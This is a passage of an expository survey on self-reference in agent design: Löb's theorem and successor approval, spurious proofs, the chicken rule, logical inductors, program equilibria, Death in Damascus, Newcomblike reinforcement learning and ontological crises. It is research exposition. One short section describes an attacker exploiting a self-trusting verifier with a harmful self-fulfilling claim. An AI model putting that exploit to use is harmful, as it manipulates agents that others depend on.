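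Suppose the suggester proposes switching to a new version of the agent that has the same design but a better suggester. The agent cannot work out in advance everything the new version will do, or it would have little need to switch. But it could still argue that the new version will depart from its fallback only when it has a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback, and that whatever it does will therefore be at least as good.

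This argument requires that whatever the new version proves is true. Let G(a) mean that action a is at least as good as the fallback. The agent must prove □G(a) → G(a) for every action a, including those it has never considered. If both versions use the same axioms, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only if it can already prove G(a) for every action. It would have to prove that no action is worse than the fallback, not even setting fire to the warehouse. Sensible axioms do not prove that, so the agent cannot approve the new version.

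The Löbian obstacle is that an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does solely on the grounds that this reasoning is sound. When the proof fails in Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent takes its fallback action and keeps its old software, so it is too conservative but keeps running.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, has the same difficulty and a second one. It cannot prove that a given rewrite is better than its fallback, which is to stay as it is, because it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the machine might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one.

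### Partial ways around it

One way around the obstacle is to have each version use weaker axioms than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. Fallenstein and Soares note that the agent can rewrite itself only seven times in this way. A designer could start with a higher number, but each rewrite would still lower it by one.

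Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that does not run out, but it relies on a narrower kind of trust. Each theory proves that the next is right about statements of the form "at every time *t*, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. For example, "such-and-such" could be "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". If the agent discounts later rewards, it can also put its comparisons of expected utility into this form, and can then justify rewrites indefinitely.

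The restriction on the statements is essential. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories in which each theory proves the next one sound without restriction. Every theory in such a sequence has only "nonstandard models", so it is false of the ordinary whole numbers.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a simpler restriction, under which the second agent could serve only as an assistant that proves theorems, without acting on them. For a machine that modifies itself, this might mean putting some of its source code off limits. Such a machine keeps working, but it cannot rewrite itself completely, which the Gödel machine was meant to be able to do.

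### The button that nobody presses

Why not simply give the agent an axiom stating that its later versions reason correctly? By Löb's theorem this would make its axioms inconsistent, but Fallenstein and Soares also describe what goes wrong in a case that needs almost no logic. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button at least once and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same source code. It reasons as follows:

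1. Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I wait again, I will do so only because I have proved that the button will still get pressed later.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I may wait.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent waits, then goes through the same argument at the next step and waits again, so it never presses the button.

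Each deliberation in this story ends quickly with a definite choice to wait, so a limit on thinking time would make no difference. The agent waits forever because it confidently repeats the same mistake.

An agent that relies on ZFC alone avoids the mistake. It cannot complete step 3, so it cannot prove that waiting is safe and presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that any method of removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee safety. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues did this to escape the obstacle, but it turned out to have the paradox in almost the same form.

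A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that the argument has no starting point. Each step relies on a later one, and no step establishes that the button is ever pressed. If there were only a hundred steps, the agent would know at the hundredth that it had no later self to rely on, so it would press the button, and its earlier versions would have been right to wait.

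This objection removes much of the practical worry, because most real tasks have deadlines. A small penalty for delay also works, because it makes pressing the button today slightly better than waiting until tomorrow. But somebody has to build the deadline or the penalty into the agent's goal, since the agent in the paradox has no reason to add one.

### Five dollars or ten

Self-reference can also lead an agent to make a bad choice quickly. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* works through an example in which the agent knows its own source code and that of its simple world, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in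 which x is greater than y, and the $10 if the search ends without one.

This may not be safe, even though taking the $5 seems to require proving something absurd. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent then finds this proof, or an earlier one that also favours the $5, and takes the $5.
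3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this conclusion, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and P is true. The agent mistakenly treats a logical "if … then" as information about what would happen if it acted differently. More thinking does not help, because a longer search is what allows the agent to find the spurious proof.

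In this example the agent takes the $10 only by default, but removing that default may not fix the problem. An agent that treats both bills the same way would accept any proofs about them, starting with the shortest, and then choose the better bill. In the simple world it takes the $10. But if the world is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the complicated part and stay short, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

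A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when reasoning about the case where it does. In another example, an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, because it would be insane at the time. If this is the only reason it turns left, its estimate provides no useful information about the road on the right.

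### The chicken rule and its costs

A spurious proof depends on what the agent knows about its own search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an agent is vulnerable to such proofs if it knows the order in which it would find proofs, and so knows that it would find "if I take the $10, I get $0" before the true alternative.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that became known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once. If the axioms proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take the $10, and the axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, they cannot prove that the agent will not take the $10.

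The chicken rule also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields $0, it could combine the two results to prove that it will not take the $10. The rule excludes that conclusion, so the agent finds only proofs of the actual payoffs and takes the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an algorithm that gets the same effect without a separate rule. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. It looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second best, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it could prove that it will not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best outcome,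 since a false premise implies anything. It would then take the $10 or another action that provably does as well, so an action can no longer look bad merely because the agent will not take it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents in predictable worlds, some version of this is unavoidable. If an agent knows its search order, it can guarantee the best result only if its search begins, for each action, with a value at least as high as any possible outcome. But he does not regard the chicken rule as a wholly satisfactory solution, for three reasons:

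- The agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself.
- It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

- The rule does not carry over easily to probabilities. In one framework, "take any action that has probability zero" might only raise the probability to something infinitely small.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their algorithm needs a halting oracle, which no program can replace, to check whether a proof exists. They accept this because they meant the algorithm to define the best choice, not to be run. The algorithm can also recommend the wrong choice when it evaluates a different agent. Suppose that agent always chooses Low, although High would be best and Medium second best. The algorithm can prove that the agent does not choose Medium, so it can also prove that if the agent chooses Medium, the best outcome follows. This statement is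 true only because its condition is false, but if the algorithm checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

Defying proofs about its own actions can also harm an agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma in which an agent that goes along with a proof of its own action is open to spurious proofs, while one that defies the proof is open to the troll bridge problem. In a simple version, an agent gains by crossing a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses because its chicken rule forced it to. If the agent's axioms are consistent, the rule never forces it to cross, so the bridge is safe.

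Let P now be "if the agent crosses, the bridge falls". If P had a proof, the agent would stay where it is unless the chicken rule forced it across, in which case the troll would bring the bridge down. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. It therefore refuses to cross a safe bridge. The agent has finished its reasoning and made a decision, though an observer might think it is stuck.

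### Proofs of limited length

Real agents cannot search through all proofs, but a version of Löb's theorem still holds for reasoners with limited resources, as Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Take a statement about a program that searches proofs of up to *k* symbols. Roughly, if the axioms prove that, for all large *k*, the statement is true whenever it has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then it has such a proof once *k* is large enough.

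Critch had to assume that the proof system is efficient in certain ways, including that the record of checking a proof is at most a constant factor longer than the proof itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) instead proves that the record's length grows at most polynomially with the proof's length, which is a weaker bound but sufficient for the theorem. The paper uses the theorem mainly to show that two programs can cooperate by proving things about each other.

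These results mean that a time limit doesn't always protect an agent from the five-and-ten problem. A short enough search ends before the agent finds the spurious proof, but a longer finite search may reach it. The theorem applies only above some threshold for *k*, so it doesn't follow that an agent with a small budget would ever have the problem.

Someone else might also exploit the effect. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers a policy that trusts its own verification. Such a policy ends up accepting any claim that it can establish would be correct if it accepted it. An attacker could choose a harmful claim that comes true through acceptance. For example, if the agent sells whatever it has concluded it will sell, the claim might be "The warehouse will sell all its shelving this week." The agent would not be deceived about any fact, because the claim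 would come true.

### Beliefs as prices

These problems arise for agents that treat a statement as either proved or not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an algorithm that assigns every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it computes more. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of everything else that follows from the axioms, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

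Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow process of deduction publishes more theorems each day. Traders see the prices and place orders to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it, where an efficient trader is one that can compute its orders for day *n* in time at most polynomial in *n*.

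Suppose the market keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger *n*. A trader who sells one share a day takes in 30 cents a day and pays out $1 about one day in ten. Its profit averages 20 cents a day, and the total grows without limit. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake, so its price has to approach 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

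Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. It learns patterns well before the deductive process confirms them. For example, given a sequence of programs that all stop, it learns to assign a probability near 1 to "this program stops", even if the programs take far too long to run. Given programs that never stop, it may never become certain that they run forever, but it learns to assign a probability near 0 to their stopping within any time limit that a program can calculate.

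This bears on one of the landmines Turchin lists, the question of whether mathematics can have a consistent basis. A logical inductor that works from PA cannot prove that PA is consistent. But suppose each day has a limit on proof length, which may grow quickly as long as a program can compute it. If PA is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to "no proof within today's limit leads to a contradiction" approaches 1. The probability it assigns to the unrestricted claim, that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor remains uncertain whether PA is consistent, but it continues to assign probabilities to other claims.

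### A sentence about its own price

A price can also depend on itself, as with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worthless, so they should sell. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents leaves the market with no stable price.

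Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader might buy one share at 40 cents, half a share at 45 cents and none at 50 cents, and sell above that. Between buying and selling, there is always a price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, with one such sentence for each day, the price approaches 50 cents. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents.

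The price is a fixed point, like a reflective oracle's answer to the contrarian program, but here a program can compute it without randomness. On any given day the price is either slightly below the threshold or not, so the sentence is true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can check afterwards. But the price is so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can predict the result well enough to profit from it. An agent that asked itself such a question would get a number as its answer, and that number would fluctuate less and less.

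### Trust in later beliefs

Logical inductors also obtain a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to agents that rely on proof. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 and let 𝔼ₙ(X) be the market's expected value for it on day *n*. For a later day *f*(*n*), Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

𝔼ₙ(X) ≈ 𝔼ₙ(𝔼_f(n)(X)),

where the difference tends to zero as *n* grows. The market already expects today what it expects to expect later. It will not settle into a state in which it values something at 20 cents while predicting that it will value it at 70 cents tomorrow.

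They also prove that, conditional on its later price for a statement being above, say, 90 cents, the market already gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%. A proof-based agent would need "if I later prove it, it is true" to hold for every statement, without exception. The market's guarantee is weaker because it is approximate, holds only in the long run and requires a slightly blurred threshold. With a sharp threshold, a sentence that is false whenever its own price is above the threshold would be a counterexample.

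Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. An agent with a deadline therefore cannot tell whether the algorithm's probabilities will be reliable by then.

The algorithm also does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Adding a decision rule can bring back the five-and-ten problem. Suppose market prices imply that the agent will almost certainly take the $5. To evaluate the $10, the agent might divide the price of "I take the $10 and get $10" by the price of "I take the $10". Both prices are close to zero, and traders have little to gain by correcting an error in their ratio, because the agent rarely tests it by taking the $10. If the price of "I take the $10" is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

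Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy in which the agent takes each action with some small probability. If it meets similar choices often enough, it can eventually learn the results of actions it would otherwise avoid. However, the agent must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse, and the remedy doesn't help with a choice that arises only once.

### Successor trust and working systems

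Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents preserve their properties from one version to the next, which is known as tiling. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several decision rules. They ask about expected outcomes instead of requiring a proof about every successor, which is closer to how a practical agent would have to choose.

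*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rewriting is not in itself the difficulty. It proves that a self-modifying program of a certain standard form can turn itself into any other program in finitely many steps, and that it can change any part of its working code. The theorem does not guarantee that the new program will be better. It also applies to specially constructed programs, although the paper presents it in connection with language models.

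Guaranteeing an improvement is harder. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a modification only after verifying it, and uses self-referential programs to show that verification has gaps. Restricting the agent to a finite set of proposals and to evaluations of limited length closes these gaps, but better measures of quality alone do not.

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected generally to work on agents that rely on proof, on the grounds that AI's recent success came from a shift away from logic and towards statistical learning. This is a strong objection to treating the five-and-ten agent as a forecast of what language models will do, since they do not choose their words by searching for proofs in PA. Fallenstein and Soares had conceded that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defended it as a natural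 tool for an agent to reason about its successor's source code when the goal is very high confidence in some property of that code.

None of these theorems describes the behaviour of a working system, though the restriction to finite proposals and limited evaluations resembles ordinary engineering practice. A company that compares a new model with its predecessor on a fixed set of tests avoids the Löbian obstacle because it asks for evidence instead of a proof, but it has no guarantee about situations the tests leave out.

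## Choices that depend on a prediction of the choice

An agent's best action may depend on what others expect it to do. For example, a supplier that expects the warehouse agent to accept any price will quote a high one, so the agent may want to predict the supplier's response before deciding how to bargain. When each side predicts the other, deliberation can fail to reach a decision even if neither side doubts its goal or its world-model.

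### Two programs that run each other

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a case of this kind when the players submit programs that read each other's code and choose for them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a version in which each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Each player therefore ends up with $1 if both defect and $3 if both cooperate.

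A natural program to submit runs the other program and copies its choice. If only one player submits such a program and the other knows it, the other does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But if both players submit one, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever returns a choice. A time limit would end the chain, but the innermost program would have no choice to copy, so the programs waiting for its output would have none either.

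*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the regress by having programs compare their texts instead of running each other. Its program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most $1. The two copies therefore form a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

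Tennenholtz proved a similar result for games in general. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest that the others can hold them to by acting together. Programs that compare each other's text and punish any deviation can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least that minimum, as long as the players can reach the outcome by choosing independently. His programs contain no loops, so they always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows more general programs and reduces payoffs according to the computing time the programs use.

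Comparing texts is fragile because the programs must match character for character. One extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

### A small chance of not looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and added a random stopping rule. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each call has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The innermost program then cooperates, and each program above it copies that choice.

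The probability that the chain is longer than *n* calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the average number of calls is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends with probability one, after 20 calls on average. The probability that it exceeds 60 calls is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

Defecting against this program earns less than cooperating. A program that always defects takes its $1 and receives $3 only when the other program cooperates without first simulating it, so it earns 1 + 0.05 × 3 = $1.15 on average, compared with $3 for cooperating. A smaller ε lowers the defector's average further but makes the chain of calls longer. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests that a program that recognises a partner of its own kind could shorten the process by drawing the length of the chain at random and skipping the calls in between.

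Programs can also cooperate by proving things about each other. Critch studied a program named FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if *k* is large. The dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got this wrong at first. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail. But if there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, they would find it and do so, which would make the statement true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

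This search always ends because *k* limits it, and it needs no coin flip. But the result depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld explains in the interview that if two programs each defect when they can prove the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, both will find a proof and defect.

Proofs are also hard to obtain in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulator only has to run it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that a randomised simulator and a proof-based FairBot cooperate, and that neither player can gain by switching to another program.

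### Three players and shared simulations

The coin toss stops working when there are three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each call then leads to 1.9 further calls on average, so the calls tend to multiply. Let *h* be the probability that a call eventually finishes. Either it ends at once, or both of the calls it makes have to finish:

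h = 0.05 + 0.95h².

The solutions are 1 and 0.05/0.95, which is about 0.053. By a standard result on branching processes, the smaller one is the probability that a call finishes, so a call has roughly a 95% chance of never finishing.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the depth of the simulation in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and the position of the first number below ε determines how many earlier rounds a program simulates. Each program removes the beginning of the sequence before passing it to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer rounds left. A program with none left acts immediately. These programs halt against each other with probability one. They can sustain every outcome that gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot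 achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. If there is only one simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are real and that their choice can no longer influence the other's, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each new simulation has, say, a 1% chance of failing to start, which ends the chain. There are then on average 99 simulated encounters for each real one, and the agents cannot tell from inside which kind they are in.

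An agent that might be in a simulation has a reason to cooperate. Defecting benefits the agent only in reality, and in a simulation it can cause the agents who are watching to defect. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the game, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can outcomes in which one agent extorts the other. The agents can work out what to do without knowing whether they are simulated. Unlike a person who wonders whether the whole world is a simulation, they know exactly how their world and its simulations work and are unsure only of their own place in them.

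### Death in Damascus

A single agent can also go back and forth between two options if someone predicts its choice. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made popular in 1978. A woman meets Death in Damascus, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo, and Death will wait in the city where he predicts she will be. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the journey subtracts 0.1.

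| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| She goes to Aleppo | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Let *p* be the probability that she goes to Aleppo, and suppose that Death's prediction matches it, so that he waits there with probability *p*. Going to Aleppo is then worth

0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.9 − p,

and staying in Damascus is worth *p*. If she is sure to stay, Aleppo looks better by 0.9. If she is sure to go, Damascus looks better by 1.1. If she always switches to the better city, she never finishes deliberating.

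*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent with this problem, Carl, who follows causal decision theory and so judges an act by what it would cause. His choice of city cannot change where Death has already decided to wait. Each time Carl settles on a city, he concludes that Death will be there and wants to go to the other one. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Either choice is evidence that Death will be in the same city, so this agent stays and saves the 0.1.

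The philosopher Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a more gradual process, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out as an equation. As the woman leans towards one city, her own leaning is new evidence about where Death will be, and she recalculates. Her probability of going to Aleppo changes at a rate proportional to Aleppo's current advantage:

dp/dt = k[(0.9 − p) − p] = k(0.9 − 2p).

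Here *k* is a positive number that sets how fast *p* changes. Since *p* rises when it is below 0.45 and falls when it is above 0.45, it settles at 0.45, where the two cities are equally good.

A computer would have to do this in steps, adding k(0.9 − 2p) to *p* each time. Each step multiplies the distance from 0.45 by 1 − 2k. Starting from *p* = 0, this gives:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 20 |
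|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| k = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| k = 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch to the better city | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same agent with the same preferences either settles or alternates forever, depending on how strongly it reacts to each new calculation.

Even when *p* settles, it is only a probability and doesn't determine which city she chooses. In Skyrms's model she can only stay or go, so the gradual process ends the instability but leaves her undecided. Under James Joyce's version of causal decision theory, she can use a chance device, if she has one, that sends her to Aleppo with probability 0.45. If Death knows these odds but not the result, she survives 49.5% of the time. If he can also predict the device, he finds her whichever city she goes to.

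Nor is 0.45 quite the best probability to commit to. Her expected payoff from a device with probability *p* is

p(0.9 − p) + (1 − p)p = 1.9p − 2p²,

which is highest at *p* = 0.475. The gain over 0.45 is only about 0.001, but it shows a difference between two ways of evaluating a choice. In her deliberation she compares the cities while holding Death's prediction fixed. When she commits to a probability, she also changes the prediction.

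### Choosing what one would regret

Philosophers disagree about whether she may pick a city knowing that she will immediately wish she had picked the other. Richard Jeffrey held that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that the agent would still prefer it after deciding on it. Neither city passes this test. Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper accept the instability as the correct answer, while Joyce and Frank Arntzenius recommend the mixed choice. Simon Huttegger used a model of gradual deliberation to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory. Khan shows that the model fails to give a firm answer in Death in Damascus under a plausible account of how the agent's beliefs change as she deliberates.

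The argument for ratifiability is that someone who picks a city and immediately wants to leave it seems to be acting on a judgement she knows is out of date. Without a chance device, though, the requirement rules out both cities however long she thinks, and she will be in one of them tomorrow anyway. If she never decides, she stays in Damascus, which is what evidential decision theory recommends. A designer could give an artificial agent a similar default, such as taking the cheaper option after ten reversals. This would end the deliberation, but the predictor could still foresee the choice.

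### Learning when the environment reacts

An agent that faces such choices repeatedly might learn what to do from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards in environments that react to their policy, the probabilities with which they choose each action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. While other drivers can't tell which to expect, careful driving may look best. But once they know that the car is always careful, they cut it off more often, which makes its journeys slower and less safe.

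The agents in this work estimate the value of each action from past rewards. A greedy agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate and tries the others with a small probability, which usually shrinks over time. A softmax agent can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimates, and it gradually settles on the action with the highest.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. This means that no other action would do better than the ones the agent takes, given how the environment reacts to that policy.

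A ratifiable policy can still be a poor one, as Newcomb's problem shows. In Bell and colleagues' version, a predictor puts a prize worth 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and a second box always contains a prize worth 5. An agent that always takes only the closed box gets 10 each time. But whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes adds 5, so the learner can settle only on taking both, which earns it 5 each time.

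The same problem casts doubt on regret as a measure of how well an agent learns. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward of the best action it could have taken. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that in a version of Newcomb's problem, minimising regret means choosing the policy that earns the least.

In other environments, the learner never settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy have only small effects on the environment, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In their basic version of Death in Damascus, survival gives a reward of 10, travel carries no penalty, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A greedy agent never divides its choices evenly, so its policy cannot converge. Its reward is low because its next move is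 always easy to predict. If it explores 1% of the time, it averages about 0.2 per round, while an agent that tossed a fair coin would average 5.

Softmax agents do better in some cases. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which the agent still gets 5 if Death finds it in Aleppo, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Over 5,000 rounds, the agents reliably learned this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action environment in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy, and they proved that a softmax agent there almost surely never settles on a policy.

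They suspect the same is true of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They have no proof, but in five simulated runs a greedy agent kept switching from one favourite move to another, at longer and longer intervals. The share of rounds in which it played rock did not settle either. The agent never froze, since it made a move in every round.

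### Later work on reactive environments

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises this setting to environments that run a copy of the agent. For example, such an environment can compute what the agent would do if its history were the same but all its rewards had been zero.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies instead of single actions. Where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges a policy by its worst possible result. In their version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $10 and $1, taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent took one box above that threshold and both below it. It also chose the best policy in Death in Damascus.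 In the Newcomb test, however, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Debmalya Mandal and colleagues began a separate line of work in 2023 called performative reinforcement learning. They retrain an agent repeatedly, each time on the environment that its last policy produced. If the environment reacts mildly enough, a version of this process leads to a stable policy, which is the best one for the environment it creates. But another policy might create a better environment, so *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for an algorithm that finds the best policy overall.

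In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops the assumption of mild reactions. There may then be no single stable policy that does not randomise, so the learner draws a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always leads to local stability, which means roughly that no small adjustment would improve the average result. After *T* rounds, the possible improvement from small adjustments is at most a constant divided by √*T*. But larger improvements may still be possible. Mandal constructs an environment in which, for every mixture, some other policy would do better by at least a fixed margin in the environments that the mixture creates.

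## What happens to a goal when the world-model changes

A learner that never settles on a policy can still measure its success by the same rewards. An agent whose goal concerns things in the world may lose even that measure, because a better world-model may not contain those things. Suppose the warehouse agent has to keep a cold store at 4 °C, and its designers wrote the goal as a formula about the movement of atoms. If the agent later replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new description of the cold store may not include atoms, in which case it can't apply the formula.

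This is an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011) illustrates it with much the same example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent may understand the world better than before, but it cannot calculate how well any plan serves its goal. De Blanc argues that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. The crisis is therefore a more plausible cause of a stall than most of Turchin's landmines, since an agent can run into it without any interest in philosophy.

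### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. He does this for finite-state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state produces an observation. Both models have the same actions and observations, because the agent keeps its motors and sensors, but their states may differ.

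The translation consists of two tables of probabilities. For each new state, the table φ lists the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. For each old state, the table ψ lists the probabilities of the new ones. The match must depend on how the states behave, not on their names. If the two models are identical except for the names of their states, the tables should match the states perfectly, and if the models are nearly identical, the match should be nearly perfect.

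A good pair of tables lets each model predict what the other predicts. For the new model, the test has four steps:

1. Take a new state and translate it into old states with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action does from there.
3. Translate the result back into new states with ψ.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction for that action.

De Blanc also runs this test in the opposite direction, and checks that matched states produce the same observations.

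He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite if something has zero probability under Q but a positive probability under P. The result also depends on which distribution is the approximation. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the approximation treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

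Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new models' tables of transitions for an action, and A₀ and A₁ their tables of observations. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

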